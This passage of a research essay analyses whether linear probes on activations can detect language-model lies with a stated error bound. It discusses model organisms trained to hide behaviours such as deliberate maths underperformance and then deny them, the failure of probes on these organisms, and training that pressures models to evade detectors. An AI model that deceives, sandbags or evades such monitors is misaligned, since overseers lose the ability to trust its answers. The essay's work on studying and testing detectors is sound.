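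We can replace shape with "lie or honest answer" and colour with the subject, say money or health. A probe fitted to answers about money then has an error rate on answers about health of approximately

> Φ(−αs),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and s measures how far apart lies and honest answers about health are, relative to their spread. This assumes that we re-centre the threshold for the new subject. If s = 2.33, the error is 1% at α = 1, 12% at α = 0.5 and 32% at α = 0.2.

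In a linear network with one hidden layer, the alignment at the end of training depends only on the data:

> α = (1 − √(νᵢₙν_out)) / (1 + √(νᵢₙν_out)).

Here νᵢₙ is the strength of the part of the inputs that depends on the *combination* of the two concepts, divided by the strength of the part that depends on shape alone, and ν_out is the same ratio for the training targets. If either ratio is zero, the alignment is perfect, and if both are 0.25, the alignment is 0.6. Clean labels make ν_out zero, but Yang and colleagues note that it can be substantial in next-token prediction, where the targets are random samples. In deeper linear networks, extra layers improve the final alignment if the targets are better aligned than the inputs.

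The alignment also changes during training. It can rise above its final value and then fall, and if the initial weights are small, it can stay near 1 for a very long time. Two networks trained with the same recipe could therefore differ in alignment because one trained for longer. If a class of models is defined by a training process, the definition must also specify when training stops.

Non-linear steps can weaken the alignment further. For two common types of non-linearity in very wide networks, Yang and colleagues prove that the alignment is never stronger after the step than before it. They tested this on the language model Gemma 4 E2B using 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish. Removing one non-linear step just before the point where they read the activations improved the alignment for all 18 concepts. It improved or preserved the accuracy of transferred probes for 17,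 with an average gain of about one percentage point.

A guarantee doesn't require perfect alignment. If the combination of shape and colour has its own direction, perpendicular to the shape direction and equally strong, the alignment is zero and a probe fitted only to red objects performs at chance on blue ones. But a readout along the shape direction still works for both colours. Low alignment is therefore a reason to fit probes to varied data, but it doesn't rule out a good readout.

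The exact solutions cover two concepts in simplified networks, and extending them to deep non-linear networks is difficult. Frequency in the training data also seems to matter, judging by the contrast between capitals and chief executives in GPT-J and OLMo 7B. These results show which properties of the training process a model clause should state, but they don't imply that any particular process makes deception linearly accessible.

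### Models that someone trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues ran the widest test of how detectors vary between models. Their study covers 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and 13 *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw.

The researchers tested the 31 models on trivia questions that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, adding one of 64 instructions that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. All four of their detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This trend is encouraging for a clause that covers future models, but it is little help in estimating the remaining error. On GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models, the best single-layer detector reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91.

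The 13 organisms are versions of Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, each with one of seven kinds of hidden behaviour. One kind is assuming that the user is a woman, and another is deliberately getting maths questions wrong in English but not in other languages. To make each organism, the researchers wrote a prompt describing the behaviour and collected the original model's responses under that prompt. Another model made small corrections to the responses, and the researchers then fine-tuned the original model on them with the prompt removed. The organisms discuss the behaviour in their *chain of thought*, the written reasoning before an answer, but deny it in the answer.

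The drop in accuracy on the organisms, mentioned earlier for two probes, affected all three detectors that don't read the chain of thought:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false facts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
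| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These values are medians. The third detector uses the model's probabilities of answering yes or no, not its activations, so only the first two rows are relevant to readouts.

The researchers fitted every detector afresh to each organism, so outdated detector weights can't explain the drop. The facts probe was already at chance when a prompt alone made an ordinary Qwen model deny knowing the user's gender, so its failure on this behaviour comes from the inputs. The "did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 with the prompt and lost accuracy only after fine-tuning. The behaviour was the same in both cases, so that failure comes from the change to the model's weights. A hypothesis that held for ordinary Qwen models could therefore be false for fine-tuned versions of them, or the procedure for finding a readout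 could stop working on them.

The organisms are a narrow sample, made from two closely related models with one training method. Cooney and colleagues expect that the organisms' lies still resemble prompted ones. Lying that emerged at another stage of training might look quite different inside the network.

### How anyone knows that a model is lying

A lie depends on what the model believes, so researchers who build a test have to establish the model's beliefs. Cooney and colleagues point out that doing so is already a form of lie detection, which makes the test partly circular. It can include only lies that some method has detected in at least some setting, so it may leave out the hardest ones to detect.

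We can express the problem as a bound. Let v be the share of a model's lies that the verification method can confirm, and let m be the detector's miss rate on those. The test says nothing about the rest, so

> miss rate on all lies ≤ vm + (1 − v).

If v = 60% and m = 5%, the limit is 43%. Nobody can measure v, because that would require counting the lies that the method fails to confirm.

To check the organisms' beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded responses in which the chain of thought gave no clear sign of the belief. They also set tasks that depended on the belief indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar can reveal the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.5 gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% of these tasks on average, and the Qwen 3.6 ones in 78%. On disguised maths questions, the organisms that deliberately fail at maths reasoned about underperforming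 94% of the time. This is better evidence than exists for most earlier organisms. The researchers surveyed seven families and found, for most of them, little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

Selecting lies by their chain of thought favours any detector that reads the chain of thought. A language model that judged the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the organisms, and Cooney and colleagues attribute part of this to the selection. The selection could also make lies easier for probes to detect, if beliefs that appear in written reasoning are represented more strongly in the activations.

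Other kinds of evidence have their own problems. If researchers inferred beliefs from activations and used those labels to test a readout of the same activations, the test would mostly cover beliefs that can be read from activations. They could instead rely on how the belief got into the model, for example through a prompt or training data. This doesn't require detecting the belief, but it assumes that the model accepted the information, which is doubtful for implausible claims.

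The circularity weakens good results more than bad ones. Good performance on confirmed lies may not extend to unconfirmed lies. If the labels are correct, poor performance is harder to explain away, because selecting confirmed lies should have made the task easier.

### What a failed probe refutes

The two probes do worse on trained lies, which is evidence against them, but a probe's failure doesn't rule out a better readout of the same activations.

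Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, tested new probes on the Qwen 3.6 versions of the same seven kinds of organism. Their single-layer linear probes had median AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer, compared with 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe. The results are not directly comparable, because the newer probes were trained on a more varied set of falsehoods, the test questions were different, and the researchers chose the best layer using the test results. Even so, the higher scores suggest that the earlier probe missed some linearly accessible information.

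In another test, they removed the chain of thought and asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully. An average of linear probes from several layers had a median AUROC of 0.90 across the seven kinds of organism and an eighth that they themselves had trained. For the organism that fails at maths, the AUROC was only 0.62.

That low score may be due to the labels rather than the probe. In its reasoning, this organism tends to write that it is "trained to" underperform, not that it does. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that, when asked about its goal without any context, it may not believe it has one. When they included an earlier example in the conversation of the organism getting a maths question wrong, the AUROC of their non-linear probe rose from 0.63 to 0.93. If their suspicion is right, some of the responses labelled as lies were sincere, and even a perfect lie detector would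 have scored badly on them.

Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their organisms to evade a detector. Training a model against a detector can change what the detector reads, so the model clause must also specify how much pressure training put on the model to evade detectors.

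## The complete statement, its error budget and how to test it

To support a guarantee, a hypothesis must specify the models, activations, readout, kinds of deception, inputs and error. The candidate below specifies all six. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has shown that any current model satisfies it.

| Blank | Candidate |
|---|---|
| Models | Every network that one published training recipe can produce, provided that no detector's score influenced the training |
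| Activations | Layer 56 of 80, with 8,192 activations, averaged over the tokens of the finished response |
| Procedure | Fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights to 800 lies and 800 honest responses of each covered type, then set the threshold to flag 1% of routine answers |
| Target | 1 if the response asserts something that the model believes to be false in that conversation, and nobody has asked for fiction; otherwise 0 |
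| Coverage | At most 1% of deceptive responses in deployment fall outside 20 listed types of lie |
| Deployment | Replies to customers of one product, where no kind of covered lie has more than 10 times the share of all deception that it has in the test |
| Tolerance | The readout misses at most 1.1% of the lies in the test distribution |

In one sentence, the hypothesis is:

> For every model in the class, the procedure returns w, b and a threshold t such that w·h(x) + b ≥ t for at least 98.9% of the lies in the test distribution, and deception in deployment satisfies the coverage and deployment clauses.

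The statement follows the definition that Lee and colleagues propose, with a loss of 1 for each miss, averaged over lies only. It adds a class of models, a procedure for finding the readout, and the two clauses about deployment. Those two clauses concern what the model does and when, not linear representation, and they could be false even if the readout worked perfectly on every listed type.

The fitting method comes from Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, who trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and read them at layers 30 and 56 of Llama 3.3 70B. The procedure has to run afresh on each model because further training can change the truth direction. After they trained the model in a way that made it broadly misaligned, the best truth direction at layer 56 was about 55 degrees from the original one (a cosine of about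 0.58).

The phrase "in that conversation" matters too, because it can change whether a response is labeled a lie. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it makes the statement. Some earlier work counted it as a lie if the model held a contradictory belief in any context.

### The combined bound

Let κ be the share of deceptive responses in deployment that fall outside the covered types. This includes statements that mislead without being false. Let ρ be the share of the lies in the test that carry the label "honest", and let m be the upper limit on the miss rate for the lies that carry the right label. In the worst case the readout misses every mislabelled lie, so

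> true miss rate in the test ≤ (1 − ρ)m + ρ ≤ m + ρ.

Moving to deployment multiplies this rate by at most the shift factor B, and we have to count everything outside the covered types as missed. Therefore

> miss rate in deployment ≤ κ + B(m + ρ).

The derivation relies on the following premises:

- The labelled lies in the test are independent, and the auditor used none of them to fit the readout or set the threshold.
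- B holds for every kind of covered lie, however finely we divide them. An auditor who compares only broad types must also assume that the miss rate within each type is the same in testing and deployment.
- The limits on κ, B and ρ are correct. The test measures none of them.
- No honest response in the test carries the label "deceptive".

If the readout catches all of 3,000 labelled lies, the limit m is about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. With ρ = 1%, B = 10 and κ = 1%, the bound is 1% + 10 × (0.1% + 1%) = 12%. Deception outside the covered types contributes 1 percentage point, the limited size of the test contributes another, and label error contributes the remaining 10.

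| Change to the example | Bound |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| 30,000 lies without a miss instead of 3,000 | 11.1% |
| κ falls from 1% to 0 | 11% |
| B falls from 10 to 2 | 3.2% |
| ρ falls from 1% to 0.1% | 3% |

Ten times as much testing therefore reduces the bound by less than one percentage point. The auditor who needs a miss rate below 5.2% would have to reduce ρ to about 0.32%, or about one in every 310 lies mislabelled. If ρ reaches 9.8%, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. For comparison, a second review changed about a quarter of the labels in Anthropic's August 2026 study, although only lies mislabelled as honest count towards ρ.

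The bound assumes that the readout misses every mislabelled lie. It would be only 2% if the readout caught mislabelled lies as often as the others, but labels and readouts can fail for the same reason. Suppose an auditor labels a response as a lie only when the model's written reasoning mentions the deception. Smith and colleagues point out that such labels mark all unverbalised deception as benign, so a test that uses them can't distinguish a deception detector from a detector of *verbalised* deception. A readout trained on the same labels would also learn to classify unverbalised deception as benign.

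The last premise can be wrong for many of the responses labelled as lies without weakening the bound much, but the bound becomes useless if almost none of them are lies. If a share φ of these responses are really honest, the true lies make up only 1 − φ of the test set, and m in the bound becomes m/(1 − φ). With φ = 50%, the bound rises only from 12% to 13%. With φ = 90% it is 21%, and with φ = 99% it exceeds 100%, because only about 30 of the 3,000 cases are then real lies. Smith and colleagues think existing test sets may contain almost no real deception when the deception we want to catch is strategic.

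### Why label error is hard to reduce

They argue that testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers currently lack such examples. Labelling a response as strategic deception requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. They describe three ways this labelling goes wrong.

**Reflexive behaviour.** A stick insect deceives predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. Their example of a reflex in a language model is a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice. It probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. The target in our candidate depends on what the model believes, regardless of its purpose. The model may know that its answer is wrong, or training may have taught it that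 the right answer is different for Alice, and the transcript can look the same in both cases.

Experiments can help to distinguish reflexes from strategies. A dog that whines at the door to go out and play may have a theory about its owner's beliefs, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely. Researchers can likewise change what a model has been told about its listener and see whether its false statement changes. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception in language models, describes a related method that compares a model's behaviour under different incentives to deceive. It also describes strategic deception as harder to measure than false output, because measuring it requires detecting a goal.

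**Role-play.** Many test sets place a model in an invented scenario. In one example from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a secure facility is still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, which MASK would label as dishonest, but it also described its posture and tone of voice, as if it were writing fiction. Smith and colleagues asked models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Most models rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess who had written the MASK prompts, Gemini often named an AI safety researcher.

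Our candidate excludes fiction that somebody asks for, but it doesn't settle what to do when the prompt presents a scenario as real and the model treats it as fiction. This question arises for MASK and for the insider-trading scenario that several probe studies use, which also gives the model an elaborate persona, as a trading bot called Alpha.

A model may also state a falsehood because it takes the prompt as an instruction to do so. The prompts in one dataset contain a hazardous multiple-choice question, a statement that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon, and a request for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. This open admission makes it doubtful that the model was trying to deceive the user. Cooney and colleagues also found errors in this dataset's labels.

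**Prompts that change beliefs.** Researchers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and label a contradictory statement in another as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then kept claiming to be Qwen unless they gave it strong evidence to the contrary or used prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When they instead used a MASK scenario or the prompt "Pretend you are Qwen", telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. They conclude that the first prompt probably changes what the model believes about itself, in which case its false claim is sincere.

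These three problems mostly cause honest or ambiguous responses to be labelled as lies, which increases φ. Labels can also miss real lies, which increases ρ. In another MASK scenario, a church's staff know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks about it. The model admits that the staff know but invents reassuring details, such as that the rodents never come near the sanctuary. MASK checks only whether the model lied about the staff's knowledge, so it labels the response as honest. Smith and colleagues found generally low agreement between MASK's labels and the judgments of a language model that read the full transcripts. When they reviewed the disagreements, they frequently sided with the language model.

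Labels based on instructions to be honest or deceptive, like those Natarajan and colleagues used to train their probes, have a related weakness. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a control in which the responses stated no answer, so none could be a lie. Probes could still detect which instruction the model had received. A high score on such labels may therefore mean only that the probe detects the instruction.

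### How much context changes a belief

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether role-play changes belief. They had models play characters such as Darwin and measured how the truth probe scored statements that the character would have believed but that are false today. On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 the average score of true ones. They also had the model assert such a statement, challenged it, and recorded how often it defended the claim. On Llama 3.3 70B, three kinds of training gave the following results:

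| Training | Rise in truth score | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper training in the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% |
| Narrow harmful training that causes broad misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

The last row concerns a different set of falsehoods, and its truth score covers only those about historical atrocities. Prompts alone and training on in-character answers both changed what the model said but changed the truth score little. This suggests that much role-play leaves the underlying belief in place, which would make labelling easier. In the middle row, however, two reasonable tests of belief disagree. The model's behaviour suggests that it holds the character's views about as firmly as the misaligned model holds its own, but its truth score moved less than half as far as the misaligned model's. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge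 that their probes may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

Ordinary conversation can also shift a model's stated beliefs. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, report a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, and a 27.2% shift in Grok 4's stated political beliefs after it read texts from the opposing side. An auditor who identifies a belief at the start of a long conversation can't assume it will remain at the end.

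Newer models may be easier to interpret in this respect. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that the most capable models are much less inconsistent when researchers elicit the same belief in different ways. But it also finds that beliefs change meaningfully as a model reasons, so copies of one model that have reasoned differently can hold different beliefs. This makes "the model's belief" ambiguous, so the target has to refer to the belief of one copy at one point in a conversation.

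### What could answer the case

Smith and colleagues do not think the difficulties are insurmountable. They expect that identifying strategic deception in AI systems is possible in principle, since researchers have identified it in some animals. They consider several workarounds but think none is sufficient alone.

Because our candidate tests for known falsehoods, we don't need to establish the model's motive, but we still need to establish what it believes. Fine-tuning a belief into the model isn't enough, because the model may not accept it. Models trained to lie also tend to admit it readily when asked, which makes the test too easy. On the eight hidden-goal organisms that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, the model's own answer to a follow-up question had a median AUROC of 0.91, the same as their main probe. An *activation oracle*, a language model that answers questions about another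 model's activations, reached 0.94.

The model organisms that Cooney and colleagues built are the best partial answer so far, because they act on the hidden belief in tasks unlike those they were trained on. They reduce φ, since there is good evidence that the labelled lies are lies. They don't bound ρ, because the method can confirm a lie only if the model's behaviour reveals the hidden belief somewhere.

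Actions may provide better evidence of a model's beliefs than words. When a chatbot contradicts itself, the contradiction doesn't show which statement it believes. But if an agent reports that a test passed and then quietly works around the failure, its behavior suggests it believes the test failed. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying such agents, but warn that apparent deception in realistic settings has many competing explanations. Geng and colleagues applied the same principle by designing tasks in which each choice of tool corresponds to a belief.

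An auditor could use actions to estimate ρ. Suppose agents' actions expose 940 lies, and the usual labelling method, applied without knowledge of those actions, labels all of them as lies. The 95% limit on ρ is then 3/940, or about 0.32%, which is what the auditor in the example needs. Since m is also a 95% limit, both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence. The weak point is the assumption that lies exposed by actions are no easier to label than the rest. Both methods would miss a lie that leaves no trace in either actions or reasoning.

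Another proposal tests a lie detector without labelling individual responses. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and only one of them gets the detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the time. The test would have to use varied games, because in a game such as Werewolf a detector could succeed just by recognising which role a player has. The test was also hard to run in 2025, because models struggled to lie well without a private scratchpad, and a player who could read the scratchpad would need no other detector.

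Even if such games worked well, they would not put a limit on the miss rate. Suppose a player tells ten lies in each game and loses if the opponent catches any of them. A detector with a 50% chance of missing each lie, independently of the others, would almost always catch at least one, so the win rate would be nearly the same for a miss rate of 50% as for one of 1%.

### Falsifiable assumptions in cryptography

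Cryptographers also prove that systems are secure if some assumption holds, and they have asked which assumptions are suitable for such proofs. Naor (2003), in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, argues that if an assumption is false, there must be a constructive way to show it. Otherwise a proof establishes only that either the system is secure or the assumption is false, and we might never find out which.

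Naor describes this as a public challenge. The designer of a system publishes a random problem, a challenger tries to solve it, and a referee checks the solution. For the assumption that factoring is hard, the problem is a product of two large primes. The challenger submits the primes, and the referee multiplies them.

A random challenge can miss rare failures. Suppose we assume that no attacker can factor more than a small share ε of products, but twice that share are easy to factor. The assumption is false, but a randomly chosen product will almost certainly be hard to factor. Naor lets the challenger choose from a random collection of roughly 1/ε products, which probably includes an easy one. The challenge contains a short formula for the collection, so the referee doesn't have to list it.

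Naor then grades assumptions by how much work the referee has to do:

| Grade | The referee's work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε | Factoring is hard |
| Falsifiable | May grow with 1/ε | Taking certain roots modulo a product of two primes is hard (the RSA assumption) |
| Somewhat falsifiable | May include running the challenger's program | A given signature scheme is secure |
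| None of these | Nobody knows how to tell who has won | Knowledge of exponent |

The last row is the knowledge assumption described earlier. If a challenger submits a program that produces valid pairs, the designer can always reply that an extractor for it exists but nobody has found it yet. Naor attributes the problem to the order of quantifiers, since refuting the claim means showing that no extractor works.

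In *Cryptographic Assumptions*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) propose a different standard, which is to rely on assumptions that are independent of any particular system. They were concerned about a growing number of complicated assumptions that were hard to separate from the systems built on them. By their standard, "this probe catches this model's lies" is a poor basis for a guarantee about the probe, just as "this scheme is secure" is a poor basis for a proof that the scheme is secure. Our candidate does only somewhat better, because its tolerance clause names a specific probe and its limits on κ and B concern the deployed model's own deception, which is what the auditor wanted to find out.

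### The matching game for a readout

We can write a similar game for the tolerance clause:

1. The auditor publishes the model, the fitted readout, its threshold and a program that draws prompts from the test distribution.
2. The challenger claims that the readout misses more than 1.1% of the lies.
3. The referee draws prompts, runs the model and keeps every response that is a lie, until there are 3,000.
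4. The referee computes their scores and counts the misses. If the true miss rate were 1.1% or less, there would be 44 or more misses less than 5% of the time, so 44 misses are enough for the challenger to win.

Most of the testing is mechanical. Running the model takes a known amount of computation, and each score is a weighted sum of 8,192 numbers. The referee needs more lies as the tolerance shrinks, much as the referee's work grows in Naor's second grade of falsifiability. If the hypothesis were that the readout catches *every* lie of some type, a single missed lie of that type would refute it.

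The game can't get past step 3, where the referee has to know which responses are lies. If the challenger points to a false statement with a low score, the auditor can reply that the model believed the statement or was playing a role. To settle the dispute, the referee needs to know what the model actually believed, and no known computation can determine that. Naor describes a similar problem with the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, where the referee can't tell whether the attacker has won.

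Cryptographers sometimes give the referee of a test secret information. For example, to test whether a generator's output looks random, the designer can publish pairs of strings, one random and one from the generator, and keep a record of which is which. A model organism is similar in that the researchers know what they tried to make the model believe. But that attempt may have failed, so their record of its beliefs could be wrong, while the cryptographer's record is correct by construction.

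The referee could instead adopt a rule that anyone can apply, such as treating the model's answer under a neutral prompt as its belief. Cooney and colleagues did this for their trivia questions, and they regard the resulting test mainly as a way to compare detectors, partly because some role-playing prompts may change what the model believes. With such a rule the game can finish, but it tests a claim about the rule. Lies that the rule classifies as honest count in the error budget as ρ. In the example, the label error from using such a rule adds 10 points to the bound.

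### Whether any linear readout exists

The game tests only one fitted readout. If that readout fails, a defender of the hypothesis can say that a better one exists, just as a cryptographer can say that an undiscovered extractor exists. But linear functions are simple enough that a referee with enough correct labels could rule them all out at once.

The answer comes from a theorem in Cover's *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (1965). Given p points in d dimensions, there are 2^p ways to label the points as lies or as honest. The theorem counts how many of these labellings some linear readout can separate perfectly when the points are in *general position*, which means roughly that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on.

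Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding one point at a time. Let C(p, N) be the number of separable labellings, where N is the number of adjustable weights. For a readout with a constant b, N = d + 1. Consider a separable labelling of the first p points. If some boundary that separates them also passes through the new point, we can nudge it to either side, so the new point can take either label. Otherwise only one label is possible. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one weight, so the first case covers C(p, N − 1) labellings. Therefore

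> C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1).

Starting from C(1, N) = 2, this gives

> C(p, N) = 2 × (sum of "p − 1 choose i" for i from 0 to N − 1).

In two dimensions, N = 3. A line can separate three non-collinear points under all 8 labellings, but it can separate four points under at most 14 of 16. For the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that give one diagonal pair one label and the other pair the other label.

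For a layer with d = 8,192, the formula gives:

| Labelled responses | Share of labellings that some readout separates |
|---|---|
| Up to 8,193 | 100% |
| 16,000 | 99.9% |
| 16,386 | 50% |
| 17,000 | About one in a million |

A sample of a few thousand responses therefore cannot refute the claim that a linear readout exists, because some readout would separate them perfectly even if the auditor had assigned the labels by tossing a coin. For the same reason, perfect separation is no evidence for the claim. Real activations may violate general position, for example by lying close to a subspace of a few hundred dimensions, and a smaller sample could then refute the claim.

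If the labels were unrelated to the activations, perfect separation would be extremely unlikely above about 17,000 responses. Larger samples also leave less freedom in choosing the readout. Below N responses, nearly every new response is *ambiguous*, meaning that some perfect separators of the sample classify it as a lie and others as honest. The proof above implies that the ambiguous share, averaged over separable labellings, is C(p, N − 1)/C(p, N). When p is well above 2N, this is about 1/(p/N − 1). Reducing it to 5% would take about 172,000 labelled responses.

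If no readout separates the lies in the sample from the honest responses, the challenger can prove it by giving a weighted average of the lies' activations that equals a weighted average of the honest ones. Any readout gives the two averages the same score, so it can't put all the lies above a threshold and all the honest responses below it. The midpoint examples earlier were the simplest cases. By a standard result in geometry, the proof needs at most d + 2 responses, which is 8,194 here, and the referee can check it with simple arithmetic.

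The proof depends on every label it uses. If 1% of labels are wrong, a proof that uses 8,194 responses relies on about 82 wrong labels on average, and correcting just one could make the sample separable. The proof also rules out only *perfect* separation, whereas our candidate allows 1.1% misses. A fair test would have to find the readout with the fewest mistakes, which is computationally hard in general.

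An auditor can also test the readout on held-out data, by fitting it to one part of the sample and measuring its misses on the rest. If the labels are random, the readout will still fit the first part perfectly when there are few enough responses, but it will do no better than chance on the rest. Good results on held-out lies are therefore evidence that a readout exists, at least for that distribution. Poor results are evidence only against the fitting procedure. This is one reason to include the procedure in the hypothesis, which a few thousand held-out responses can then refute.

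**A limit on the readout's norm**, meaning the length of its weight vector, makes the existence claim itself easier to refute. Suppose that every activation vector has length at most R, the weights have length at most W, and each score must be at least γ away from the threshold on the correct side. We can treat the constant as one more weight, on an activation that never changes. Write each label as s = +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest response. If a readout fits all n labels, adding up its n margins gives

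> nγ ≤ W × (length of the sum of s × h over all n responses).

For random labels, the signs mostly cancel, and the average squared length of that sum is at most nR². The share of labellings for which it is long enough to satisfy the inequality is therefore at most

> (RW/γ)²/n.

The number of activations does not appear in this formula. If R = 1, W = 4 and γ = 0.25, then (RW/γ)² is 256, and with 3,000 responses a readout can fit at most 8.5% of all labellings. Without the limit on W, it could fit all of them. With the limit, a few thousand responses can provide evidence for or against the claim, and a standard optimisation program can determine whether any allowed readout fits.

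The auditor has to choose W before seeing the results, or a defender could raise it after each failure. A small W makes the hypothesis easier to test but more likely to be false, because a faint deception signal may need large weights to reach the required margin. Such a signal would be a poor basis for a guarantee anyway, since large weights also amplify small errors in the activations.
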